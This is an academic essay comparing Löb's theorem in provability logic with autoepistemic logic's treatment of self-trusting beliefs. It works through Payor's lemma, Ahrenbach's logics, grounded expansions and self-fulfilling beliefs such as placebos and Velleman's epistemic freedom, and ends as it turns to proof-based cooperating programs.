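Let U be PA with r as an extra axiom. U proves that if U proves p, then p. Löb's theorem also holds for U, so U proves p. PA therefore proves r → p and, by necessitation, □(r → p). The right-hand side of the equivalence then reduces to p, so PA proves r ↔ p.

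Adding "if this theory proves p, then p" to PA therefore has the same effect as adding p. If p is ⊥, the new axiom is the statement that the theory containing it is consistent, and adding it makes the theory inconsistent.

The operator L seems to work like the provability claim in r. In the premise Lp → p, Lp refers to the finished belief set, which includes this premise and its consequences. If the agent adopts more premises, Lp refers to the larger set. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński read L this way, as a theory's reference to its own theorems, which makes Lp → p almost word for word the sentence r. Yet they conclude that p is not a theorem, while U proves p. Moore's definition permits either answer.

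The results differ because U can prove general facts about what it can prove from what, before it is settled whether p is provable. It applies these facts to a Löb sentence to get a proof of p. An autoepistemic agent has no such facts to work with. Its deductions treat Lp as an atom, and only the conditions on the finished belief set connect Lp to p. These conditions require the set to contain Lp exactly when it contains p, which is possible whether or not the agent believes p.

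### Believing in one's own consistency

A consistent stable set does not contain ⊥, so by Stalnaker's third condition it contains ¬L⊥, which means the agent believes that its beliefs are consistent. This belief is not evidence of consistency, since the inconsistent stable set also contains ¬L⊥. Konolige makes a similar point about the schema Lφ → ¬L¬φ, which holds only for consistent stable sets. Adding it to his logics does not change their expansions, so an agent cannot use it to discover that its beliefs are incoherent.

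PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. This suggests that GL is the wrong logic for a stable agent to reason in, and McDermott and Doyle's scheme confirms it. With GL in the role of S, their equation becomes

T = Cn_GL(A ∪ {¬Lφ : φ ∉ T}).

Suppose that T is a consistent solution:

1. T does not contain ⊥, so ¬L⊥ is one of the assumptions.
2. ¬L⊥ is equivalent to L⊥ → ⊥.
3. L(L⊥ → ⊥), by necessitation.
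4. L⊥, by the Löb axiom.

Lines 1 and 4 contradict each other, whatever the premises A are, so nonmonotonic GL has no consistent expansions. The inconsistent belief set is an expansion only if the premises are inconsistent in GL, because a set that contains every sentence adds no assumptions. The empty premise set therefore has no expansion, and neither does Lp → p, from which GL with necessitation derives p but no contradiction.

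S5 fails in the opposite way, by allowing too many expansions. A sceptical reasoner who uses S5 can never conclude that the agent lacks a belief, since some expansion contains it. Under GL, the same reasoner must accept every sentence, because there are no expansions and so none that omits it.

Konolige's restriction of the assumptions to sentences ¬Lφ where φ is L-free does not save nonmonotonic GL, because ⊥ is L-free and so the argument still works.

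One could also apply necessitation only to theorems of GL and not to the agent's assumptions, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia* does in defining derivations from assumptions. This blocks line 3, but GL proves ¬L⊥ → ¬L¬L⊥, its version of Gödel's second theorem. An agent with a consistent solution would then believe that it is consistent and believe that it does not believe this, which is the defect of McDermott and Doyle's first logic.

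GL conflicts with stability, and the details of the equation make little difference. If a consistent stable agent does not believe a sentence φ, it believes both L(Lφ → φ) and ¬Lφ, so it rejects the Löb axiom for φ.

### Listing beliefs and listing non-beliefs

A computer could list every theorem of PA by going through all finite strings of symbols in order, checking whether each one is a correct proof, and printing the last line of each proof it finds. Every theorem would eventually appear, along with a finite piece of evidence that it is a theorem, and necessitation depends on this kind of evidence.

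There is no comparable evidence that a sentence is unprovable. An unprovable sentence never appears on the list, but at any given moment some theorems with very long proofs have not appeared yet either. If a computer could also list the unprovable sentences, we could run both lists until a given sentence appeared on one of them. This would decide, for every sentence, whether it is provable in PA, and no algorithm can do that if PA is consistent. So PA could not satisfy an analogue of Stalnaker's third condition for all unprovable sentences, even if Gödel's theorem allowed it to prove some of them unprovable.

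An agent that uses propositional logic and has finitely many premises can show that p does not follow from them just by finding an assignment of truth values that makes the premises true and p false. Milnikel's *A Sequent Calculus for Skeptical Reasoning in Autoepistemic Logic* combines ordinary rules of proof with rules for proving that something is unprovable, which derive statements about such assignments. For finite premise sets, one can use these rules to decide whether a sentence is in every expansion.

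With infinitely many premises, the question of whether every expansion of the premises contains φ becomes Π¹₁-complete. It is this hard because it quantifies over infinite belief sets, and the completeness result means that no simpler definition works in general. Even a machine that could tell which sentences PA proves could not answer it.

The difficulty also appears in Milnikel's calculus. To reason from Lθ, we have to consider every finite derivation that could have given the agent its belief in θ, because knowing only that θ has some proof is not enough. An infinite premise set allows infinitely many of these derivations, so the rule for Lθ needs infinitely many premises of its own.

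Perlis observes that no computer could list the beliefs of a fully introspective agent who knew enough arithmetic. The agent's inconsistency comes instead from the sentence b, which is equivalent to ¬Lb. The argument about b does not assume that a computer could list the agent's beliefs, so an agent that could somehow survey all its non-beliefs would run into the same contradiction. Löb's proof does not assume this either, and it applies to any theory or reasoner that has a Löb sentence and satisfies the derivability conditions.

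### Worlds that see themselves

The accessibility relation between possible worlds explains why self-support leaves a choice open in autoepistemic logic but not in GL. *Uniform semantic treatment of default and autoepistemic logics* notes that the sets of worlds used as belief states often also serve as models for S5. Suchenek calls them universal Kripke structures. Every world in such a set is accessible from every world, including itself, whereas no world in a GL frame is accessible from itself.

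We can compare them by trying to solve x ↔ □x, the equation for a Henkin sentence. In a frame with one world that sees itself, □x has the same value as x, so the equation holds whether x is true or false.

In a GL frame, x must be true at every world, so there is no such choice. At an end world, □x is vacuously true, so x is true. We can then work down level by level, as in the proof of Löb's axiom, to show that x is true at all the other worlds.

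The argument extends to any equation x ↔ A(x) in which x occurs only inside □. Suppose that two solutions differ somewhere in a GL frame. Then there must be a world w where they differ although they agree at every world accessible from w, since otherwise we could move from one disagreement to another forever, which a GL frame does not allow. But the value of A(x) at w depends only on the values of x at worlds accessible from w, even when boxes are nested, because accessibility is transitive. The two solutions therefore agree at w, which is a contradiction. This is why solutions in GL are unique up to provable equivalence.

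Uniqueness can fail even if no world sees itself. In an endless chain of worlds where each one sees all the later ones, x can be true everywhere or false everywhere. Uniqueness depends on whether we eventually reach worlds where x's value does not depend on its value in other worlds.

The self-trust premise leads to the same sort of loop in autoepistemic logic. If p is the only atom, then under Moore's test the world with ¬p is possible exactly when Lp is false, and Lp is false exactly when that world is possible. Treating that world as possible therefore passes the test, and so does ruling it out.

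Removing the loop makes the answer unique, but which answer it is depends on the starting point. In a GL frame, x is true throughout because everything is provable at an end world. If only tautologies counted as provable at end worlds, x would be false there, hence false at the worlds below them, and so on. The solution would still be unique, but x would be false throughout.

The result of applying the operator D from Moore's test depends on the starting point in the same way. Given the premise Lp → p, D leads to E({p}) from the contradictory state and to E(∅) from total ignorance. The well-founded construction is also biased toward ignorance, so it gives a definite answer for this premise, and that answer is the reverse of Löb's.

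Arithmetic has this starting point because PA with the extra axiom □⊥ is consistent and so has models. In these models every sentence counts as provable, just as at an end world. If PA proves □p → p, the conditional holds in them too, so p is true in them. A consistent stable agent believes ¬L⊥, so it rules out the one case in which self-trust would have committed it to p.

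## Four self-referential premises worked in both logics

We cannot construct a Löb sentence in the language of autoepistemic logic, but we can add a new atom ψ and take ψ ↔ (Lψ → p) as a premise. This lets us compare the two logics on the same premises. In provability logic, we ask whether a theory that proves the premises must also prove p, where □ stands for provability in that theory. In autoepistemic logic, we ask which belief sets the premises allow.

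Marek and Truszczyński state which expansions of Lp → p are iterative. For the other premises, a few of the autoepistemic results were derived in earlier sections. The rest are worked out here from the definitions and do not come from a published source.

### Self-trust alone

In autoepistemic logic, the premise Lp → p has two expansions, E(∅) and E({p}), and only E(∅) is moderately or strongly grounded. By Löb's theorem, if a theory proves □p → p, it also proves p.

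According to nLab's *Löb's theorem*, we can show a sentence is provable by proving it under the assumption that it is provable. The corresponding derivation of p from Lp only permits Moore's agent to believe p. The other three cases strengthen the premise in different ways, and two of them require the agent to believe p.

### A Henkin sentence for belief

The premise p ↔ Lp makes p a Henkin sentence for belief, because p is true exactly when the agent believes it. It combines self-trust, Lp → p, with its converse, p → Lp, which Moore used to conclude that he has no older brother.

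Its expansions are E({¬p}), where the agent derives ¬p from ¬Lp, and E({p}), where it derives p from Lp.

Adding the converse replaces the neutral expansion E(∅) with E({¬p}), because an agent with no opinion about p would notice that it did not believe p and conclude that p was false. E(∅) had a smaller kernel than E({p}), which had kept E({p}) from being moderately grounded. Now every stable set containing the premise contains either p or ¬p, and neither expansion's kernel includes the other's, so both expansions are moderately grounded.

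In K45, the agent can even reach p without assuming Lp. Suppose its belief set is E({p}), so that it may assume ¬L¬p:

1. L¬Lp → L¬p, from ¬Lp → ¬p by necessitation and axiom K.
2. ¬L¬Lp, from line 1 and the assumption ¬L¬p.
3. Lp, from line 2 by axiom 5.
4. p, from line 3 and the premise.

This is circular in the same hidden way as the derivation of p from {¬Lp → q, Lp → p}. The agent lacks the belief in ¬p only because it believes p.

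E({¬p}) is the only strongly grounded expansion. In the form the definition requires, the premises are Lp → p and ¬Lp → ¬p. For E({¬p}), only the second is a generating premise, and with the assumption ¬Lp it gives ¬p at stage 0. For E({p}), only the first is generating, and the agent cannot use that premise until p has been derived. In default logic, the two premises become "from p, infer p" and "if p is not among your beliefs, infer ¬p", which together make p false by default.

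Bogaerts's test for grounded fixpoints gives the same result. Suppose an agent with the belief set E({p}) readmits the worlds where p is false. Then Lp becomes false and the premise is true in all of those worlds, so the agent had no independent reason to exclude them. An agent with the belief set E({¬p}) does have an independent reason to exclude the worlds where p is true, because if it readmits any of them, Lp is still false and the premise is false in those worlds.

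In arithmetic, by contrast, a theory that proves p ↔ □p also proves p, by Löb's theorem. The strongly grounded agent reaches ¬p by way of ¬Lp, but the theory cannot take the corresponding route, because a consistent theory of this kind never proves that a sentence is unprovable. With the self-trust premise, the agent simply didn't believe what a theory would prove, whereas here it believes the negation.

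### Giving the agent a Löb sentence

Now suppose that the agent has the self-trust premise Lp → p and the premise ψ ↔ (Lψ → p), where ψ is an atom. The second premise is equivalent in propositional logic to three simpler ones:

- p → ψ
- ¬Lψ → ψ
- Lψ → (ψ → p)

An agent that did not believe ψ would derive it from ¬Lψ → ψ, so ψ must be in T. The agent may then assume Lψ, so the other two conditionals make ψ and p equivalent. If p is also in T, the agent derives p from Lp and ψ from p, so T is E({p, ψ}). If p is not in T, nothing supports ψ, and T fails Moore's test. So there is exactly one expansion, and it contains p.

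Without Lp → p, the agent would have no support for p or ψ even if T contained both, so there would be no expansion. The Löb sentence rules out neutrality, but the agent also needs self-trust to conclude p.

E({p, ψ}) is moderately grounded, since every stable set that contains a Löb sentence for p contains p, and here p entails ψ. But it is not an iterative expansion, so it is not strongly grounded. To see this, let p, ψ and Lp be false and Lψ true, and for every other sentence φ let Lφ be true exactly when φ is in E({p, ψ}). Under this assignment the premises, the agent's assumptions and every sentence that the later stages add are true, so the stages never include p or ψ.

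I don't think this shows that the belief in p is circular. Löb's proof derives p from these premises without assuming anything about what the agent believes. The proof needs axioms K and 4, which the logic N behind iterative expansions lacks. If the agent reasons in K4 instead, his twelve-line proof is valid with L in place of □, and E({p, ψ}) is an expansion in McDermott and Doyle's scheme.

E({p, ψ}) also passes Bogaerts's test. Suppose the agent readmits some of the worlds it had excluded. If ψ is false in one of them, Lψ becomes false, so ¬Lψ → ψ is false in that world. If ψ is true in all of them, Lψ remains true, and p must be false in each, since the agent never excluded the worlds where p and ψ are both true. Then Lψ → (ψ → p) is false in each. Either way, the agent had a reason to exclude at least one of the readmitted worlds.

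The Löb sentence on its own puts the agent in the same position as Konolige's copier agent before it trusted itself. In K45, it can deduce that it believes p, but it cannot deduce p:

1. L¬Lψ → Lψ, from ¬Lψ → ψ by necessitation and axiom K.
2. ¬Lψ → L¬Lψ, by axiom 5.
3. Lψ, from lines 1 and 2.
4. LLψ, from line 3 by necessitation.
5. L(ψ → (Lψ → p)), from the premise by necessitation.
6. Lp, from lines 3, 4 and 5 by axiom K.

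### Ahrenbach's remedy

This derivation also helps explain Ahrenbach's result that KD45 becomes inconsistent once it includes Löb sentences. If there is a Löb sentence for every φ, the agent can derive Lφ for every φ, including L⊥, which contradicts the assumption that its beliefs are consistent. If the only Löb sentence is for an ordinary atom p, KD45 remains consistent, and an agent that trusts itself about p comes to believe p.

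Ahrenbach wants to allow self-referential sentences without restriction, and to keep axiom K and necessitation. That leaves positive introspection, Lφ → LLφ, as the condition to give up. He proposes two logics, each with an operator for knowledge as well as one for belief. Let Wφ mean "I know φ". In both logics, knowledge is true (Wφ → φ) and implies belief (Wφ → Lφ), beliefs are consistent, and necessitation applies to both operators. The logics differ in a further condition on belief:

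- *Reasonable Belief*: Lφ → ¬L¬Wφ. The agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ.
- *Supported Belief*: Lφ → ¬W¬Wφ. The agent believes φ only if it does not know that it fails to know φ.

He rejects a stronger condition, Lφ → LWφ, because it would bring back positive introspection. He also leaves out negative introspection, which would do the same when combined with Reasonable Belief.

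Ahrenbach calls the resulting logics "Löb-safe" and uses a small Kripke model to show that Löb's axiom fails for belief. But the model contains no self-referential sentence, and adding one makes both logics inconsistent. Let k be a sentence equivalent to ¬Wk, "I do not know this sentence":

1. Wk → k, because knowledge is true.
2. k → ¬Wk, by the construction of k.
3. ¬Wk, from lines 1 and 2.
4. k, from line 3 by the construction of k.
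5. Wk, from line 4 by necessitation.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. This argument, known as the paradox of the knower, uses neither positive introspection nor axiom K. Ahrenbach holds that a logic of human knowledge should include Löb sentences, and k is a Löb sentence for ⊥, so he can hardly exclude it.

Allowing self-reference only for belief still leads to a contradiction. Ahrenbach's example is a sentence g equivalent to ¬Lg. If the agent knew g, then g would be true and the agent would believe it, but g is true only if the agent does not believe it. So ¬Wg is a theorem, and by necessitation so are W¬Wg and L¬Wg. Either of the two conditions on belief then gives ¬Lg, which is equivalent to g. Necessitation then gives Wg, which contradicts ¬Wg.

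His remedy works for a logic of belief alone. Suppose two worlds each see only the other, and g is true in one and false in the other. Then g ↔ ¬Lg holds in both, and the agent's beliefs are consistent. An endless chain of worlds, each seeing only the next, can accommodate Löb sentences for every p at once. The truth of ψ ↔ (Lψ → p) at a world depends on ψ only at that world and the next, so we can satisfy these equivalences on any finite stretch of the chain by working backwards from its far end. By compactness, the whole chain can satisfy them too.

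An agent without positive introspection can believe p without believing that it believes p. That may be realistic for people, but Stalnaker's second condition rules it out for a stable agent. For knowledge, giving up positive introspection does not help, because the problem comes from combining Wφ → φ, the principle that knowledge is true, with necessitation. Ahrenbach considers dropping this principle but decides against it because that would need a philosophical defence he is not prepared to give. Keeping it requires him to restrict either necessitation or self-reference.

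### Payor's lemma

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, published a lemma by James Payor that does some of the work of Löb's theorem without a Löb sentence:

If a theory proves □(□p → p) → p, then it proves p.

Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, suggests calling □p *belief*, □p → p *reliability*, and □(□p → p), the belief in reliability, *trust*. By Löb's theorem, trust implies belief. By Payor's lemma, a theory that proves that trust in p implies p also proves p.

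The proof takes six lines:

1. p → (□p → p), a tautology.
2. □p → □(□p → p), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□p → p) → p, by supposition.
4. □p → p, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□p → p), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. p, from lines 3 and 5.

Line 4 is the self-trust premise, □p → p, so we could finish by citing Löb's theorem, but the supposition makes this unnecessary. Since the theory proves □p → p, it also proves □(□p → p), and p then follows from the supposition. The proof does not use □A → □□A. Critch estimates that a proof by way of Löb's theorem would be about three times as long. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) restates each line in words for a group of people, with p as "everyone in the group cooperates", the application Critch had in mind.

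A comment on Critch's first post proves the lemma with possible worlds. Suppose that □(□p → p) → p is true at every world, but p is false at some world u. Then □(□p → p) is false at u, so u sees a world v where □p is true and p is false. Since p is false at v, the same reasoning shows that v sees a world where p is false. But □p is true at v, so p is true at every world that v sees, which is a contradiction. The proof works in any frame, including non-GL frames where worlds see themselves.

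Demski points out that line 2 is the converse of Löb's axiom, so in provability logic trust and belief are equivalent:

□p ↔ □(□p → p).

Payor's premise □(□p → p) → p is therefore equivalent in GL to □p → p. In autoepistemic logic the two premises are very different. Every stable set contains Lp → p, and so contains L(Lp → p), whether or not it contains p. An agent whose premise is L(Lp → p) → p must therefore believe p. The premise's only expansion is E({p}), which is moderately grounded because every stable set containing the premise also contains p.

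To come to believe p, the agent only needs to notice that it trusts itself about p, meaning that it believes Lp → p. Every ideally introspective agent does that, without having to assume that it believes p. Bogaerts's test therefore accepts the belief. If the agent readmitted a world where p is false, it would still believe Lp → p, so the premise would be false in that world.

But E({p}) is not an iterative expansion, so it is not strongly grounded. The agent has to derive Lp → p before it can use the premise. It cannot do this in N because line 2 of Payor's proof, Lp → L(Lp → p), is not derivable there, just as Lp → L(p ∧ p) is not. Axiom K would make line 2 derivable, and so would a weaker rule that infers Lφ → Lχ from a proof of φ → χ.

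Marek and Truszczyński thought their results indicated that axioms K and 4 were "incidental" to this family of logics. That is correct for Moore's expansions, which need only axiom 5. But once the order of derivation matters, an agent without K and 4 cannot make Payor's argument or Löb's, although neither is circular. A logic that matches default logic has this limitation because default logic treats premises as rules and has no rule about trusting a rule.

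Payor's premise is another counterexample to Konolige's view that his systems hardly differ in practice. It has no expansion in his weakest system, but it has the expansion E({p}) when axiom K is added to that system.

### From proof to probability

Most discussion of the lemma since 2023 has been on the forum LessWrong. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, a page last edited in May 2026, gives two reasons for interest in the lemma: it is simpler than Löb's theorem, and it may carry over to reasoning with probabilities.

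Demski (2023) noted in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic belief. One reason is that the distribution axiom fails. If □ₜφ means "my probability for φ is above t" and t is 0.9, an agent might give φ and φ → χ both a probability of 0.91, but χ only 0.82. Payor's proof needs a much weaker assumption than this axiom. Line 2 uses only the rule that if φ → χ is provable, so is □ₜφ → □ₜχ. This rule is plausible because χ must be at least as probable as φ when φ → χ is provable.

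In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) tried to show that the rules in this proof hold in a system that Paul Christiano and others developed in 2012. The system assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. By its reflection principle, if the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does.

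Kumar's argument treats "has probability 1" and "is provable" as interchangeable, but Demski objected in the comments that they are not. A counterexample is the sentence "My probability for this sentence is below 1." If its probability were below 1, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of the sentence. Its probability must therefore be 1, which makes the sentence false, so a sound theory does not prove it. Kumar later added a note saying that the post's framing was "somewhat confused" but that he still stood by some of its core intuitions.

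Most of the result survives if we replace provability with certainty. Suppose t is below 1 and the agent is certain of □ₜ(□ₜp → p) → p. There are two main cases:

- If the probability of p is below t, the agent is certain that □ₜp is false, and so certain of □ₜp → p. By reflection, it is also certain of □ₜ(□ₜp → p), and therefore of p. This contradicts the supposition that p has a probability below t.
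- If the probability of p is above t, the agent is certain of □ₜp, so □ₜp → p is exactly as probable as p. By reflection, the agent is certain of □ₜ(□ₜp → p), and therefore of p.

The argument does not cover the case where the probability of p is exactly t, because the agent cannot use reflection to determine which side of t the probability is on.

The first case closely resembles the calculation for Moore's agent. An agent that can tell it does not believe p therefore trusts itself about p, and Payor's premise then commits it to p. Löb's axiom fails for the same reason. If the probability of p is below t, the agent is certain of □ₜp → p but is not confident in p. As Demski wrote in 2025, an agent can think its belief about p is very probably accurate while giving p a low probability.

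In provability logic, the lemma gave a shorter proof but not a new kind of cooperating program. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a March 2026 post, reports that proving cooperation requires looking two worlds into a frame with Payor's approach and four with Löb's. A later post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, reports that Payor's condition for cooperating is equivalent to the older one based on Löb's theorem.

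Critch has also conjectured a version for agents that can search only for proofs of limited length. Suppose there is a short proof that x is equivalent to "there is a long proof that if x has a short proof, then x". Then, he conjectures, x has a proof of medium length. He had not yet written out the calculations when he described the conjecture in the comments on his first post.

### How much introspection each belief needs

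The four cases differ in what an agent would need in order to derive p. Suppose that it may use axioms K, 4 and 5, and may assume ignorance only about L-free sentences, as Konolige proposed:

- From L(Lp → p) → p, it can derive p with axiom K alone.
- From Lp → p and a Löb sentence, it can derive p with axioms K and 4.
- From p ↔ Lp, it can derive p with axioms K and 5, but only if it assumes ¬L¬p.
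- From Lp → p alone, it cannot derive p.

The first two derivations do not depend on what the agent already believes. The third does, because the agent may assume ¬L¬p only if its belief set does not contain ¬p, and for this premise, a belief set without ¬p already contains p. To exclude only self-supporting beliefs, we should therefore accept p in the first two cases and reject it in the other two. Moderate groundedness is too permissive because it accepts p in the third case, and strong groundedness is too strict because it rejects p in all four.

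Bogaerts's test gives the right answer each time. So does McDermott and Doyle's scheme with K4 in place of N. In the last two cases, K4 cannot derive p even with all the assumptions that the scheme allows. To see this, take a set of worlds where p is true, which all see one another and which correspond to the belief set E({p}). Add a world where p is false, which sees itself and all the others. The premises and the assumptions are true at every world, but p is not. (K4 still permits the self-supporting belief for the nested premise ¬L¬Lp → p, as N does.)

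The table shows the results for each standard. For provability, □ replaces L, and the entry gives the result for a theory that proves the premises about its own provability.

| Premises | Moore | Moderately grounded | Strongly grounded | Provability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lp → p | E(∅), E({p}) | E(∅) | E(∅) | proves p |
| p ↔ Lp | E({p}), E({¬p}) | E({p}), E({¬p}) | E({¬p}) | proves p |
| ψ ↔ (Lψ → p) | none | none | none | need not prove p |
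| Lp → p, ψ ↔ (Lψ → p) | E({p, ψ}) | E({p, ψ}) | none | proves p |
| L(Lp → p) → p | E({p}) | E({p}) | none | proves p |

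## Beliefs and proofs that make themselves true

An agent can have at least three reasons to accept "if I believe p, then p". Its beliefs about p may be reliable, its believing p may bring p about, or p may consist in the agent's believing it. The premise is Lp → p in each case. But if the agent believes p on the basis of this premise alone, it may well be wrong when its reason for the premise is reliability, and it is bound to be right in the other two cases.

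### One formula for three reasons

A woman who keeps a careful diary trusts her beliefs about dentist's appointments. If she believes she has one today, she does, because she forms such beliefs only by looking in the diary. A high jumper knows that if she believes she will clear the bar, she will, because only doubt ever spoils her run-up. Suppose a club counts as members exactly those people who believe they are members. Then anyone who believes she belongs is right.

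Lp → p excludes only the case in which the agent believes p and p is false. The diary keeper, the jumper and the club member can all exclude that case, so they can all accept the formula. They differ in what would happen if they came to believe p in a new way. Suppose the diary is blank today, and its owner assumes that she believes she has an appointment, recalls that she is reliable about appointments, and concludes that she has one. Her belief is false, because she formed it without consulting the diary that made her reliable. By contrast, if the jumper reasons this way, she clears the bar, and a newcomer who does so becomes a member of the club.

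A language with a conditional for "if I were to believe p, p would be true" could distinguish these cases. When the diary is blank, that conditional is false for the diary keeper, although Lp → p is true as long as she has no opinion.

The difference also affects how to read Moore's test. The operator D takes a belief state B and returns the worlds where the premises are true for an agent in that state. If beliefs have effects, D(B) is the range of outcomes that could follow from being in B. An expansion, where D(B) = B, is then a state in which the agent expects exactly what that state makes possible. The jumper is in such a state whether she believes she will clear the bar or has no opinion. For the diary keeper the test is misleading, because her evidence for the premise covers only beliefs that come from looking, and the test applies the premise to a belief state that the diary would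 never have produced.

The club's rule is stronger than Lp → p. Nobody belongs without believing that they belong, so the premise is p ↔ Lp, the Henkin sentence for belief. It has two expansions, E({p}) and E({¬p}), and each is correct for the person who holds it. A causal link between belief and success gives the same biconditional if the jumper is bound to fail without the belief.

### Placebos and self-confidence

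Denecker and colleagues reject the self-supporting belief when L means "this theory entails", but accept it for an agent whose beliefs affect the world. One of their examples is the placebo effect. Let g be "I am getting better" and o be "I am optimistic". The premises Lg → o and o → g together entail the self-trust premise Lg → g.

If the patient does not believe g, the first premise has no effect, and her only substantive belief about the world is that optimism would make her better. This gives the expansion E({o → g}). If she believes g, she derives o and then g, which gives E({o, g}). Taking the placebo moves her from the first state to the second. Moore's equation has these two states as its solutions but does not describe the move between them, which is an event in her life and not a step in her reasoning.

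Their other example is a scientist's self-confidence. Believing that she can solve hard problems makes her happy, being happy makes her relaxed, and being relaxed enables her to solve them. With s for "I can solve hard problems", h for "I am happy" and r for "I am relaxed", the premises are Ls → h, h → r and r → s. Again there are two expansions. In one she believes s, h and r, and in the other she believes only the conditionals h → r and r → s.

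Denecker and colleagues remark that a lack of self-confidence can also support itself. Their three premises do not produce this, because under them a scientist who does not believe s has no opinion about it. To represent it, we have to add a premise such as L¬s → ¬s, which means that if she believes she cannot solve hard problems, then she cannot. There are then three consistent expansions, in which she is confident, diffident or neutral.

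All the stricter standards select the neutral state in these examples. E({o → g}) contains both placebo premises and has a smaller kernel than E({o, g}), and the patient cannot derive g before she believes it. So a patient who follows a stricter standard never benefits from a placebo. Her beliefs are as accurate as the optimist's, but her health may be worse.

The optimist takes a risk, however. If she is gloomy, o → g is true even if optimism does nothing for her illness, because its antecedent is false. She has to become optimistic to find out whether o → g is a sound premise.

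### A patient who reasons about the cure

In *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan describes a patient whose doctor tells him that a cure will work if he believes it will. The patient begins in the neutral state. He takes the cure on the island of knights and knaves, and the next day he starts to worry. He has no evidence that the cure will work or that he will ever believe it will. A native then gives him a Löb sentence, and the proof of Löb's theorem leads him to believe in the cure.

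An apparently weaker remark has the same effect. Let c be "the cure will work" and k be "this native is a knight". The native says only that if the patient ever believes k, he will believe c. At first this seems to replace one doubtful belief with another, but the patient, who is a reasoner of type 4, can argue as follows:

1. If I believed k, I would believe the native's statement, Lk → Lc. I would also believe Lk, so I would believe Lc. Hence Lk → LLc.
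2. I believe Lc → c, so if I believed Lc, I would believe c. Hence LLc → Lc.
3. From lines 1 and 2, Lk → Lc. This is what the native said, so k is true.
4. I now believe k, so by line 3 I will believe c. By what the doctor said, c is true.

Another of Smullyan's examples needs no island and no statement about the speaker. A theology student hears four things from his professor:

- If you believe that you will be saved, you will be saved.
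- If God exists and you believe that God exists, you will be saved.
- If God does not exist, you will believe that God exists.
- You will be saved only if God exists.

Let g be "God exists" and s be "I will be saved". The second statement gives g → (Lg → s). The third and fourth give ¬Lg → g and s → g, which together are equivalent to (Lg → s) → g. So g is a Löb sentence for s. The first statement is the self-trust premise for s, so a type 4 student comes to believe that he will be saved. Excluding self-referential sentences would not have prevented this, since ordinary information about the student's own beliefs has the same effect.

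If the doctor is right, the patient's new belief is true, because it brings about the cure. But the argument works regardless of why he accepts the premise. If the diary keeper is a type 4 reasoner and hears the corresponding remark from a native, she concludes that she has an appointment today, whatever the diary says. She was reliable until she used her reliability as a premise in this argument. A reasoner with Löb sentences can therefore safely accept Lp → p if believing p would make p true. If the only ground for accepting it is reliability, the reasoner should wait until there is independent evidence for p.

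### Adopting a belief because it would be true

People who lack a Löb sentence cannot reach the belief by this reasoning, and philosophers disagree about whether they may adopt it anyway. W. K. Clifford argued in 1877 that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that this rule makes no sense where faith in a fact can help create the fact. In one of his examples, a few bandits can rob a train full of passengers because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists before others join him. If each passenger believed the others would rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains.

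James's permission to believe and Moore's definition overlap only in part. James requires that the evidence cannot settle the question and that the person faces an important and unavoidable choice. Moore's definition has no such conditions, but it requires the belief to guarantee its own truth, whereas for James it is enough that the belief helps make itself true.

The match with J. David Velleman's position is closer. *Epistemic Freedom* (1989) considers someone who is deciding what to do. On Velleman's account, people are inclined to do what they expect themselves to do, so her prediction will come true whether she predicts that she will go out tonight or that she will stay in. She may therefore make either prediction, whatever her earlier evidence suggested. With p for "I will go out", her premises are Lp → p and L¬p → ¬p, and Moore's logic allows her to believe p, to believe ¬p, or to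 have no opinion. The two accounts treat support in exactly the same way. Velleman asks whether the evidence will bear out a belief once the agent holds it, and Moore's equation tests each belief against the premises together with the fact that the agent holds it. Rae Langton objected in 2004 that Velleman's account turns intention into a kind of faith.

Matthew Kopec (2015) and Thomas Raleigh (2017) use self-fulfilling beliefs like these as counterexamples to the *uniqueness thesis*, which holds that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any proposition. Roughly, Raleigh's principle is that someone may rationally believe p if she knows that her belief in p would be true. If she knows this about both p and ¬p, she may rationally believe either one on the same evidence.

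The conditional in Raleigh's principle has to be stronger than Lp → p. A stable agent accepts Lp → p even when it does not believe p, and this gives it no reason to believe p. Requiring Lp → p to be one of the agent's premises would exclude such cases but would not distinguish the jumper from the diary keeper, who both have it as a premise.

A defender of uniqueness can reply that the two believers have different evidence. One can observe that she believes p, and the other that she believes ¬p. Given their premises, each observation settles the question, so each body of evidence supports a single attitude. This is a good defence of beliefs that people already hold, but it does not help someone still deciding, because her evidence contains neither Lp nor L¬p and so supports neither answer.

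An evidentialist can therefore require that a belief rest on evidence the agent had before forming it. Iterative expansions impose exactly this order, since the agent may use Lp only after deriving p. For Velleman's premises, this requirement rules out every state except the neutral one, E(∅).

The requirement does not always lead to neutrality. If p ↔ Lp, someone who suspends judgment can observe that she does not believe p, which is conclusive evidence for ¬p. The only iterative expansion is E({¬p}), so a strict evidentialist has to believe ¬p. That belief is true, but p would have been true if she had believed it instead. Her evidence supports ¬p only because she began with no belief about p.

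In *Epistemic Freedom Revisited* (2020), Gregory Antill replies by distinguishing the aim of acquiring a true belief from the aim of believing the truth. Someone who picks a belief because it will come true achieves the first aim but not the second, so these cases are no exception to the rule that we should believe on evidence. This reply does not depend on the order in which evidence and belief arise. No notion of grounding captures Antill's distinction exactly, because they all compare belief sets and derivations and leave out the agent's aims. Moderate groundedness also does not correspond to Clifford's rule, although both seem to favor believing less, because moderate groundedness accepts the self-supporting belief in p when the premise is p ↔ Lp.

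Degrees of belief give a person more options. Hilary Greaves (2013) imagines a man about to leap across a chasm, whose chance of success will equal his confidence in success. Any degree of confidence would match the chance it creates, so the advice to match his confidence to the chances does not help him. If he cares about accuracy, he should be certain of success or certain of failure, since either way he would be exactly right.

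### Two programs that wait for proof

James's passengers need faith because each will rise only if he expects the others to. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes two programs in a similar position that use proof to cooperate.

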